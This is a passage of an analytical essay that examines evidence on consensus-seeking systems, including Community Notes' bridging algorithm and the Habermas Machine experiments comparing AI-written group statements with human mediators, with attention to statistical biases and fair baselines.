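| 10 helpful, all from one side | 100% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 helpful from one side, 1 not helpful from the other | 90% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| 5 helpful from each side | 100% | Yes | 0.00 | 0.49 | Yes |

When all ten ratings come from one side, either the factor or the intercept can account for them, and the combination with the smallest penalty makes the factor five times as large as the intercept. The intercept is then 0.08, but it would be 0.25 if the penalties were equal. When both sides rate the note helpful, the factor doesn't help, because it raises the prediction for one side by as much as it lowers it for the other. Only the intercept can account for these ratings, so it rises to 0.49.

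All three notes would have passed the rule that Twitter used until early 2022, which required at least 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The table also shows a drawback of the newer rule. A note with no ratings from the other side scores almost as low as one that the other side rejects, so a low score can mean either opposition or a lack of ratings.

The divide also depends on which raters the software keeps. The 2022 version first scored all notes provisionally. It then dropped raters who had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time or whose own notes had scored poorly, and fitted the model again. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. People who persistently disagree with the outcome therefore have little influence on where the model places the divide.

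Regularization also pulls raters with few ratings toward zero, which makes newcomers look like moderates. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to more than a million raters. Two political camps appeared only among raters with at least 50 ratings, while the full set formed a single central cluster. X has since added more scoring models and checks, including a rule that a note's factor must be between -0.5 and 0.5, but each model still represents viewpoint as a single number.

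### An estimated group minimum is too low

Whatever the divide, approval in each group is estimated from a sample, so taking the lowest estimate biases the result downward. If 60% of each of two groups truly approve of a statement and a study asks 25 people per group, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or 9.8 percentage points. The two estimates will usually differ by chance. The lower one is on average 0.564 standard errors below the true rate, so the expected group minimum is about 54.5%. With five such groups, the lowest estimate is on average 1.163 standard errors below the true rate, and the expected minimum is about 49%.

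| Raters per group | Expected minimum, two groups | Expected minimum, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54.5% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| 400 | 58.6% | 57.2% |

True approval is 60% in every cell of the table. The group with the lowest measured approval is partly the one with the unluckiest sample, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Group minimums from two studies therefore aren't comparable unless the studies have similar numbers of groups and raters. Dividing a sample into more, smaller groups will also lower the minimum, even when every group has the same true approval.

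The bias often doesn't cancel out when a system's statement and a baseline are rated by the same people, because it is largest when the groups agree. For example, a statement that 60% of each group supports has a higher true minimum than one with 90% support in one group and 57% in the other. But with 25 raters per group, the first statement's expected minimum is 54.5%, while the second's stays at about 57% because the group with 90% support almost never comes out lower by chance. The evenly supported statement, which is the kind consensus search tries to find, therefore scores lower on average.

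Splitting the raters, the remedy for the winner's curse, also helps here. One half identifies the least favorable group, and the other half estimates that group's approval. In the case of two equal groups, this gives 60% on average. If the groups differ, the estimate is slightly too high on average, because the first half sometimes picks the wrong group. Splitting also leaves fewer raters for the final estimate. Reporting approval in every group, with margins of error, is simpler and lets readers see whether the "lowest" group is really lower. The Polis product has no such bias if the groups' samples are independent, apart from a small bias from the added 1 and 2.

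### Does an inferred divide match a declared one?

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes with high helpfulness scores also had support from both parties by surveying Twitter users who took no part in Birdwatch, 7,387 in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. The samples were random and balanced by age, gender and activity on the site. The researchers showed everyone tweets that Birdwatch contributors had annotated, and randomly assigned people to see the tweet alone, see it with the note, or see both and rate the note's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Respondents could state their party at the end. The algorithm had no information about party. The respondents' answers didn't affect the notes' scores, so the respondents were held-out raters.

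The December survey included 38 notes and compared the bridging algorithm with the 84% rule. The April survey, with 46 notes, covered only notes that the bridging algorithm had scored highly. These are the shares who found the notes at least somewhat helpful, with margins of error for December:

| | 84% rule, December | Bridging, December | Bridging, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% (±3) | 75% (±6) | 78% |
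| Independents | 41% (±5) | 51% (±9) | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% (±6) | 47% (±12) | 48% |

Wojcik and colleagues put the gain over their baselines, which included the 84% rule, at about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Against the 84% rule alone, the table implies gains of 4 and 12 points. Approval among all respondents rose by less than 7 points, from 55% to 61%. The gain was largest among Republicans, who had liked the notes least. The algorithm was never given anyone's party, yet it picked notes with more support across parties, which suggests that the viewpoint factor is related to party.

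The size of the gain is much less certain. The margin of error on the Republican figure for bridging is as large as the gain itself. The bridging set was also small. It accounted for about a quarter of the responses in the part of the survey that tested agreement with tweets, or around nine notes if responses were spread evenly. The team also used the December survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, so the winner's curse applies to bridging's lead. The April survey was a fresh test, but it had no notes chosen by a rival rule, so it can't confirm the lead, only that approval of highly scored notes held up. Before both surveys, the researchers removed notes that had factual errors or made no sense out of context, so the figures cover only the notes that remained.

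A 30-point party gap remained in April, and slightly fewer than half of Republicans found the notes helpful. This is compatible with the scoring model, since a note can have both a high intercept and a factor that leans to one side. Birdwatch contributors may also differ from other Twitter users of the same party. But Republicans who disliked the notes may still have learned from them. In April, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and the researchers found no significant difference in this effect between Democrats and Republicans.

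Later work compares the factor with outside measures of ideology. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025), which checked the factor in 13 countries and found that it matches a left–right scale. It also partly matches attitudes to elites and institutions, which suggests that X's single number may mix two kinds of disagreement.

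Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. Wojcik and colleagues had tried a second factor in 2022 but dropped it because it barely improved predictions on their much smaller dataset. By 2026 it did help, and in a separate test on 55.7 million ratings it cut the error on held-out ratings by 6%, while a third factor cut it by only 0.3%. The researchers also estimated raters' positions from notes that weren't about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on those subjects. The second factor improved these predictions more than the main, left–right factor did.

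They interpret the new axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base this label on which topics lie far out on the axis, and the test on COVID and Ukraine doesn't prove it. But the disagreement itself looks real, and it is associated with a large difference in how often notes are published. Among heavily rated notes that caused little division between left and right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the trust axis, and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

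This finding doesn't prove that X wrongly rejects the second kind of note. Those notes have low intercepts in both versions of the model, so adding an axis under the current rule wouldn't get them published, and some may be worse notes. The finding is more useful for designing a test of consensus search. If trust in institutions divides people within both parties, a study that recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can report balanced approval and miss a serious split, just as grouping by age hid the party split in the example above.

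An inferred divide can also shift while people's politics stay the same. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the factors before and after Twitter replaced the 84% rule at the end of February 2022. Afterward, contributors divided less clearly into two camps, and so did the subset who were active in both periods. They may have become more open to notes from the other side, and they may also have learned what the new system rewards. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) explains that contributors now have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. Bertani and colleagues caution that the factors describe rating behavior and don't directly measure ideology.

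The same study asked outsiders whether the notes had improved. The researchers randomly chose 80 notes from the eight months before the change and 80 from the seven months after it, and recruited ten people per note through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants. Each person read one post with its note and judged the note helpful or not helpful. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who didn't. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, so the share of "helpful" answers rose from about 58% to 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155).

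The sample doesn't test the bridging algorithm, so this result isn't evidence against it. The algorithm selects which notes to show, but the researchers drew their notes without regard to that selection, and most of the notes in such a sample would never have appeared under a post. Wojcik and colleagues report that only the top 6% of notes had a score of 0.3 or more in the spring of 2022. At that rate, 80 random notes would include about five, and fewer would reach the 0.40 needed for display, so even if the algorithm selected notes perfectly, its selections would hardly affect the average.

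At most, the comparison can show whether contributors wrote better notes after the change, and it is weak evidence even for that. The observed difference was 0.24 standard deviations, and a study would need roughly 270 notes from each period to detect an effect of that size four times out of five. The two sets of notes also concern different posts and news, and the number of raters on the program had doubled in the meantime. The score doesn't separate raters by party, so a rise could come entirely from one side.

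A direct test would take notes written in the same period, select those that one rule would publish and the other would reject, and have outsiders from each party rate them. The December survey came closest, although its two sets of notes overlapped. Later experiments with AI-written notes go further by having people judge competing notes on the same post.

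## Do group members prefer the statement chosen for them?

Bakker and colleagues published the first large test of consensus search in 2022. The people who rated each statement had just written the opinions it was based on. The language model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and is long outdated, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is more useful today than the scores. The researchers compared the full system with versions that lacked one or more of its parts, so we can ask how much the approval predictor contributed.

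### Four versions of one model

To build the system, the researchers first had Chinchilla write statements for groups in the UK from a prompt alone, and asked the members to rate them. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on statements that members had rated well.

The test compared four versions. The first two prompted the original model, one with instructions only and the other with instructions and a few worked examples. The third used the fine-tuned model to write a single statement, with no selection. The fourth was the full system, which wrote 16 candidates with the fine-tuned model and returned the one with the highest mean predicted approval. Each session had four or five new participants and new questions, some on topics held out of the training data.

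The full system's win rates against the two prompted versions were above 70% in the main test, and 79.9% and 82.0% in a separate one. These large leads show little about how much consensus search itself contributed, because the full system also has a better writer. It could have won comfortably even if it had picked among its drafts at random.

### What the approval predictor added

Comparing the third and fourth versions isolates the effect of the predictor, because the same fine-tuned model writes the statements for both and only the fourth uses the predictor to select one. Members rated the selected statement after the system had chosen it, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the result.

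The full system won this comparison too, by much less. Bakker and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning, and ran it again for the unfamiliar topics. The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals worked out from the reported *p*-values:

| | Effect of fine-tuning | Effect of selection | *p*-value for selection | Approximate range for selection |
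|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.011 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar topics | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.0002 | 0.12 to 0.40 |

In the main test, selection supplied about 23% of the combined gain, and fine-tuning supplied the rest. The researchers describe the effect of selection as similar to a win rate of 59.4%. That is about 59 wins and 41 losses in 100 rounds without a tie, compared with about 50 of each for a predictor no better than chance. A study would need about 220 untied rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

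The win rates give about the same split. If leads are normally distributed, a win rate of 59.4% corresponds to an average lead of 0.24 standard deviations, and win rates of 79.9% and 82.0% correspond to 0.84 and 0.92. Selection would then account for a little over a quarter of the lead over the prompted versions. This check is rough because the figures come from different tests.

Selection appears to matter more on unfamiliar topics, where it accounts for 43% of the combined gain, possibly because the writer is less consistent on subjects it hasn't trained on, which would give the predictor more to choose from. But the two ranges overlap, so the difference may be chance. Selection did help both times, though. A *p*-value of 0.011 alone would be fairly weak support for a small effect, but the second result makes the effect much harder to dismiss.

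The effect is so small either because the predictor was bad at telling good candidates from mediocre ones, or because the 16 candidates were so alike that even a perfect choice would have gained little. Comparing the winner with one unselected statement can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need people to rate all 16 candidates to see how much better the best one was than the rest and how often the predictor found it.

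The predictor's training may partly explain this. It trained only on pairs that the same person had rated more than a point apart, and most of the 16 drafts probably differed by less than that.

Tessler and colleagues report a different result for the Habermas Machine, the 2024 successor to this system. When they removed its parts one at a time, they found that the selection step contributed most to members' endorsement. Its predictor had learned from people's rankings of several candidate statements for the same group, which required them to choose even between statements they liked almost equally. That could explain why selection contributed more than in the earlier system, although other parts had changed too. The predictor was a small model based on the already dated Chinchilla, yet it did better than a large general-purpose model of the time. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly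 to its training on human preferences for this task.

Neither result shows how much selection would help a different model. The 2022 test did not combine a prompted model with selection. Selection might have helped more with a model that wrote less polished drafts, and it might help a very good model less if all its drafts were acceptable.

### The least satisfied member

Bakker and colleagues also counted how often every group member at least somewhat agreed with the statement, which is equivalent to setting a cutoff on the group's lowest rating. On questions that divided the group, this happened in 40.8% of rounds with the full system, compared with 31.6% and 33.8% with the two prompted versions. The rate for the fine-tuned model without selection was between those two.

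Fine-tuning raised the ratings most but made hardly any difference to unanimity, while selection was associated with a gain in unanimity of at least seven points. The margins of error overlap, so this pattern is little more than a reason to run a larger test of whether the predictor helps win over the last dissenter, which is the purpose of a consensus search.

Requiring unanimity also magnifies small changes in individual agreement. If five members each agree independently with a probability of 80.5%, all five agree in 33.8% of rounds. If that probability rises to 83.6%, all five agree in 40.8% of rounds. Real members read the same text and don't respond independently, but the example shows how a gain of about three points for individuals can produce a gain of seven points for groups.

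Even with the best of the four versions, 59.2% of rounds with divided groups still had at least one person who did not agree at least somewhat with the statement the system had chosen as the most agreeable of 16.

### Why the aggregation rule made no difference

Bakker and colleagues tested choosing the statement that maximized the group's lowest predicted rating instead of the mean, which could help if some members remain unhappy. This made no reliable difference to people's actual ratings.

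The test had little chance of detecting a difference between the two selection rules. In the main test, the selection step had an effect of 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.09. Two rules that use the same predictor should differ by less than selection differs from no selection, and an effect of 0.05 would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

Comparing the rules also requires candidates that lead them to different choices, such as a draft that four people like very much and the fifth strongly dislikes. A model trained on statements that groups rated well may seldom produce such a draft. When one candidate has both the highest mean and the highest minimum rating, every rule selects it.

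The null result therefore applies to one predictor choosing among similar drafts for a handful of people. It is poor evidence that the rule wouldn't matter when two large political camps want different things and the candidate statements range from one camp's program to the other's. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) also found that switching methods of combining rankings changed little, though its judges were language models rather than people.

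### Better than what a member would write?

All four versions were machines, and a group that wants a joint statement could also do without one. Bakker and colleagues had members rate one another's opinions as well, and compared those ratings with the ratings of the system's statements:

| | New questions on familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average system statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
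| Best system statement against best opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

The first row makes the system look better than it is. When a group is split over a smoking ban, for example, some opinions call for the ban and others reject it, and each will annoy the other side. The average opinion therefore scores badly regardless of who wrote it or how well it is written.

Comparing the best human opinion with the system's best statement removes much of this advantage. If human opinions average 4 on the seven-point scale and their group ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the best of five will average about 4.9. If the system's statements average 5 and hardly vary, its lead drops from one point to a tenth of a point. The human opinions gain more from this comparison because their ratings vary more.

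The second row also corresponds to a procedure a group could follow without AI, in which members write down their opinions, read them all and adopt the most popular one. The system beat that procedure in about two of every three rounds on familiar topics and three of every five on unfamiliar ones. The drop may be due to chance. If each set had one untied round for each of its roughly 300 questions, the gap of 5.5 points would be about 1.4 standard errors.

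Even the best opinion is a weak human baseline, because members were asked to say what they thought, not to win agreement. They had not seen one another's opinions, had no reason to look for a compromise and could not revise. The system was given every opinion and had been trained to produce statements that groups liked. Raters could probably also tell the two kinds of text apart, since personal opinions tend to be recognizable.

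The 2022 comparison supports only the conclusion that group members usually like a statement written for the group more than another member's own view. Many competent summaries would get the same result. A fair comparison with human writers would give a person the same opinions and the same task, as Tessler and colleagues later did with human mediators.

### Leaving members out without telling them

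A high rating doesn't prove that the system used what people wrote. Members might have rated any sensible paragraph about smoking just as highly, or been generous because of the effort they had put in. Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system used members' writing by changing its input.

Every member of a group wrote an opinion as usual. For some statements, the researchers then withheld one or two members' opinions from the system, which used the remaining opinions to write and select a statement. The whole group then rated that statement without knowing that any opinions had been withheld.

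The members left out agreed less than the others, by 0.47 of a point, but their quality ratings did not reliably differ.

This shows that the statements were not interchangeable. If a statement were only a pleasant generality that would suit any group, it wouldn't matter whose opinion the system had received. Effort and good prose can't explain the gap either, because both sets of members had done the same work and were reading the same text.

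The test does not show which part of the system responded to the missing opinions, because withholding an opinion hides it from both the writer and the predictor. A writer that simply summarized its input could produce the whole gap, even if selection contributed nothing. Giving the writer all the opinions and hiding one only from the predictor would isolate the predictor's effect.

It also doesn't show why the included members agreed more. Some may have done so because the statement reflected their concerns and offered a position they could accept. Others may just have liked seeing their own argument worded more neatly.

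A group's mean rating can hide a gap of this size. If a system ignores one member of a group of five, and that person's rating falls by 0.47 while the others' stay the same, the group's mean falls by only 0.09. Ignoring two members of a group of four lowers the mean by 0.24. A system could regularly leave someone out and still do well on win rates calculated from group means. Only individual ratings, or the lowest rating in each group, would reveal this.

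### Why did people prefer the statements?

Bakker and colleagues say they don't fully know why group members preferred the statements. One explanation, which favors consensus search, is that the system found positions more members could accept. But the statements may also have been clearer or better argued than the alternatives, and a persuasive text can raise agreement by changing readers' minds rather than by finding a position they already accept. Someone who wanted a ban everywhere and then agrees to a ban in public places may have accepted a compromise or been persuaded by a good argument about privacy in the home.

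The ablation is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on statements that earlier groups had rated well. Such training can teach a model to balance opinions, but it can also teach the length, tone and structure that raters tend to like on any subject. Selection has a similar ambiguity, because the predictor may favor statements that are popular with any group.

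Swapping opinions between groups would help to tell these apart. A predictor given the opinions of a different group that had discussed the same question could still favor fluent, moderate or popular candidates, but it would have no information about the people rating them. Any advantage that disappeared after the swap would have come from fitting the statement to its group. Asking members for their position before and after they read the statement would detect some of the persuasion.

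The quality ratings are of limited help. If some participants used them to express agreement, as Bakker and colleagues suspect, a statement may win on both measures only because participants agreed with it. The exclusion test is better evidence because agreement fell while rated quality barely changed. However, it compares readers of a single text, so it doesn't measure how much of the preference for one system's text over another's came from the writing.

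## Do AI-written statements beat those written by human mediators?

When Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in 2023, they had some participants act as mediators and write statements for their groups. Group members compared these statements with the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine may have been better at finding common ground, or the mediators may have had less practice, fewer attempts or less reason to try.

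### What makes a human baseline fair

In a fair comparison, the AI and the human mediator get the same opinions, task and length limit. The length limit matters because raters may assume a longer text is more careful.

The Habermas Machine gains an advantage over a person who submits a first draft by writing 16 candidates and choosing one to submit. If one writer's drafts differ in average approval with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, the better of two drafts will score about 0.2 points above that writer's average, and the best of 16 about 0.7 points above it. The machine gains less than 0.7 points because it chooses using imperfect predictions of approval.

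Human mediators also need training, a reason to try hard and enough time to finish. The raters shouldn't know who wrote which statement, since their opinion of AI could affect how they rate the text.

Which of these conditions matter depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a machine can write better statements than people can, researchers should give the people as much time and as many drafts as they want. But a test that took away the machine's speed and its 16 drafts would mislead a town council choosing between the machine and a volunteer, because those are real advantages.

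### The mediator experiment

The experiment had 439 people in 75 groups of six, some of which were one member short. The researchers picked one person in each group at random to be the mediator, trained the mediators to write effective statements, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The bonuses could total roughly half of the base pay. Each group discussed four questions. In every round, the members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, then ranked and rated both.

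| | Habermas Machine | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Members' written opinions | Members' written opinions |
| Goal | High predicted ranking by the members | A bonus for each statement the group preferred |
| Preparation | Fine-tuning on data from 2,473 earlier participants | Instructions and training from the researchers |
| Drafts | 16, with one selected by the predictor | One statement |
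| Revision after critiques | No | No |
| Time | Seconds | Several minutes |
| Average length | 126 words | 105 words |

Human mediators are a much better baseline than the members' own opinions, which Bakker and colleagues had used. The mediators had the right task and were paid to win. But they were amateurs, and the machine was trained on ratings from hundreds of earlier groups.

The result is fairly solid. A mixed-effects model estimated that the AI-written statement had a 57.5% chance of winning a comparison, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The 364 members who weren't mediators could have made up to 1,456 comparisons over four rounds. If those had all been independent, the margin of error would have been about 2.5 points instead of 4. A 4-point margin is equivalent to about 600 independent comparisons, which is reasonable when several people judge the same pair of texts.

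Members also agreed more with the machine's statements (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their quality higher (odds ratio 1.54). An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statement. If 60% of members at least somewhat agreed with the mediator's statement, about 67% would at least somewhat agree with the machine's. For quality, a share of 60% would become about 70%. The larger effect on quality might mean that members preferred the machine's statements partly because they were better written, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

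Some of the 75 mediators could also be much better than the average. Suppose mediators' true win rates against the machine average 44%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 27% of mediators would then beat the machine more often than not. Four rounds per person are too few to identify them, but an organizer who could hire one would have little reason to prefer the machine's text.

Tessler and colleagues don't emphasize that the machine beat the human mediators. They describe the mediators as "nonprofessional" and say the machine's main promise is speed, fairness and scale. In their 2026 follow-up, they call human mediators competitive with the machine in groups of up to five, but add that a person couldn't combine the opinions of twenty people, let alone a thousand.

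A human mediator could probably read the opinions of twenty people during a live session. Opinions in the 2024 study averaged 65 words, so twenty would total 1,300 words, which most people can read in five or six minutes. A thousand opinions would take more than four hours, which is too long for a live session. But the experiments never gave the machine more than five opinions at a time, so its advantage with large groups is an untested prediction.

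### Does the lead survive a correction for length?

The machine's statements were a fifth longer than the mediators', even though the researchers had used several pilot tests to get people to write more. Longer statements can respond to more of the members' concerns, and they may also just look more thorough. Length affected the members' rankings and their ratings of agreement and quality.

The researchers therefore added length to their statistical model, which estimates how much ratings rise with each extra word and then compares the two kinds of statement as if they were equally long. The effect on agreement, for example, was 0.31 on the model's scale (the logarithm of the odds ratio). If every ten extra words had raised ratings by 0.05 on that scale, the 21 extra words would explain about 0.10 of the lead and leave 0.21.

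Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's lead in agreement remained after this correction. They don't make the same claim in the article for quality or for the rankings behind the 56% figure. The safest reading is that members agreed more with the machine's statements, but by somewhat less than the raw figures suggest.

Correcting for length can also remove part of a real difference in quality. If the machine's statement is longer because it addresses an objection that the mediator ignored, the extra words are part of what makes it better, and the correction would wrongly discount their effect.

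Correcting for word count can also remove too little, because machine text differs from human text in more than length. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared AI and human messages meant to calm heated online arguments. It found that the AI messages were longer and denser by roughly 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations, and about two standard deviations harder to read on the Flesch scale, which is based on word and sentence length. The human mediators asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. The systems and task differed from the Habermas Machine's, but this correction would leave most of these differences in place in any study.

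A simpler solution is to make both writers stay within, say, 100 to 120 words, so that nobody has to estimate how an extra word affects the ratings.

### What the outside judges noticed

The researchers also asked 155 held-out raters to judge nine aspects of the text, with five people rating each statement. The main results were:

| Judgment | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Machine higher | 0.001 |
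| Illogical | Human mediator higher | 0.022 |
| Reflects the writer's own opinion | Human mediator higher | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority's view | Machine higher | 0.037 |
| Fairly summarizes the opinions | No significant difference | |
| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference | |
| Polarizing | No significant difference | |

Even if there were no real differences, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006. Only the result for clarity and information meets that stricter threshold. The other three all favor the machine, so they probably aren't all due to chance, but none is strong evidence alone.

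In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants rated the machine's statements as more "unbiased." The closest result from the outside judges is that the machine's statements seemed less like one writer's own opinion (*p* = 0.028). That makes sense, since the mediators were ordinary participants who presumably had views on smoking or taxes, and professional training is meant to correct the habit of letting such views show. The judges saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions.

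The two may still have differed in fairness. The reported standard errors for the judges' ratings are mostly around 0.1, so a true effect of 0.2 would have reached significance only about half the time.

Still, the machine's advantage seems to come more from better writing than from better mediation. It was most evident in how clear and informative the statements were. The judges saw no reliable advantage in fairness, treatment of the minority or polarization, which are closer to a mediator's purpose. The main evidence against this interpretation is that the members themselves agreed more with the machine's statements.

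### Would one draft have been enough?

Selection was the machine's most important part in ablations from three more experiments, in which 1,692 participants in 349 groups discussed a total of 1,047 questions. The main article gives no figure for how much selection or fine-tuning contributed.

This finding makes the number of drafts more important. In the 2022 system, the statement chosen from 16 candidates beat a single draft by the same model about 59% of the time, a bigger lead than the Habermas Machine later had over human mediators. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares groups' average ratings and the second counts individual preferences. But if selection helped the Habermas Machine at least as much, a single draft from it might have done no better than the mediator's.

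Two missing comparisons would show whether the machine's advantage comes from writing drafts or selecting among them. One would compare a single unselected draft by the machine with the mediator's statement. The other would let the mediator write several drafts and have the predictor choose among them. If the mediator then did as well as the machine, the advantage would come from selection, and people could use the predictor to choose among their own drafts. Tessler and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which the machine writes drafts and a human facilitator edits them, but the mediator experiment didn't test it.

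### Are revised statements better, or only later?

The mediator experiment left out the round of critiques and revision, one of the machine's main features. In the three larger experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

But the revised statement always came second, after the members had put in more work. They might have preferred any second statement, because people tend to value what they have worked for, an effect called effort justification.

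Tessler and colleagues tested whether critiques improved the machine's statements, using 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then rated and ranked new statements, some from a machine that had received the critiques and some from one that hadn't. Participants saw both kinds at the same point in the session, after the same amount of work, so neither timing nor effort could favor either kind.

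After a correction for length, members still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher. The effect was 0.34 (standard error 0.12). If that is a difference in log-odds, like the study's other effects, it corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, with a plausible range of 53% to 64%. The ordinary comparison gave about 66%, so perhaps half of the revised statements' lead came from the critiques and the rest from effort, timing or length. That split is very rough because the two tests also compared different sets of statements.

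The experiment rules out effort as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show why the critiques helped. The revised text may have become more acceptable to everyone, or each critic may have been pleased to find their own point in it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test whether members also preferred the revision when it included only other people's critiques.

The human mediators didn't get the same opportunity to revise their drafts. A person who has read five complaints about a draft can usually improve it, so we can't tell from the 56% figure who would win after a round of revision.

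Some evidence suggests that an acceptable statement can bring a group together whether a person or a machine writes it. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within each group as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. This gap grew by about eight points on average after sessions with the machine, but didn't change in a separate experiment in which 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar shift in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. Those are the human mediators' best rounds, so the comparison favors them.

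Movement toward one side is weaker evidence of good mediation than it may seem, because persuasion alone can have a similar effect. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot reduced polarization in a US sample by 20 percentage points, and that the effect lasted a month.

### Does an AI label change the ratings?

Participants in the Habermas Machine study knew that an algorithm generated group statements. Tessler and colleagues don't say in the article whether participants in the mediator experiment knew which of their two statements came from the machine. Some may have guessed from the style.

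Knowing that an AI wrote a statement could have led participants to rate it more highly. In a May 2025 letter to the journal *Science*, which MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it is. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, similarly asks whether people would judge the same statement differently if they believed a person had written it.

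Most of the evidence on labels suggests that people react less favorably to work when told that AI did it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. Three of the six, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the others as done by people. Respondents were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. People who saw more benefits in AI reacted less negatively. But respondents judged only descriptions, and someone who dislikes the idea of an AI mediator may still like what it writes.

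Experiments with actual texts suggest that the effect depends on what people rate:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made people think a text about a policy was less accurate and made them less interested in the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for it.
- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used AI-written messages about four public policies. Some readers learned that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive.
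- PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology. They rated the AI's replies higher for empathy until they learned that a machine had written them. These students were training for the job that the AI was doing, so they may have been harsher than most people.

So labeling a text as AI-written seems to affect opinions of the text and its author more than opinions of the policy. If that also holds for group statements, the label would lower a statement's quality ratings more than members' agreement with it. But agreeing with a group statement isn't quite the same as supporting a policy, because members may also be judging whether the process treated them fairly.

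The mediator experiment may also have made authorship more important by always showing members one human and one machine statement side by side. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted profiles labeled as AI-written less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If members of the discussion groups reacted the same way and could tell which statement was which, 56% understates the machine's advantage. If they thought the machine was more neutral, as the critics suspect, 56% overstates it.

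Researchers can measure both effects by varying the author and the label independently. Here are some invented average ratings from such a test:

| | Labeled "human mediator" | Labeled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human mediator | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Written by the machine | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The machine's text scores 0.3 points higher than the mediator's under either label, and the AI label lowers the score by 0.2 points whoever wrote the text. In a study with only truthful labels, the machine's text would score 4.9 and the mediator's 4.8, a lead of 0.1. Studies of labels alone usually keep the text the same, as the Airbnb experiment did, so they can measure the effect of the label but not the difference between the two writers' texts.

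False labels mislead participants, so researchers need to tell them the truth afterward. A less intrusive option is to use neutral names and ask everyone at the end which statement they think the AI wrote. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) used names such as "Facilitator 1" and "Facilitator 2" in an experiment where groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. But neutral names can't hide whether a group has a facilitator. In the paper's second study, participants clearly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, although AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus.

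An AI label may affect what people do even less than it affects how they rate a text. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. The discussions covered a wider range of arguments even when the bot's name identified it as an AI.

### Stronger human opponents

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the mediator experiment or a test of the Habermas Machine against professional mediators. The closest newer studies have people and AI systems do related tasks.

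One of them, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), compared groups that had a human facilitator, an AI facilitator, a simple message or no facilitation. Participants rated both kinds of facilitator positively for drawing out information, summarizing and keeping the group on task. In all four conditions, 77% to 80% of participants would have liked to work with the same group again, with no significant differences. Facilitators guide a live conversation and don't have to write a text that everyone accepts, so this is only weak evidence about written statements. It does show that participants can like an AI facilitator without their group becoming more united than it would with no facilitator.

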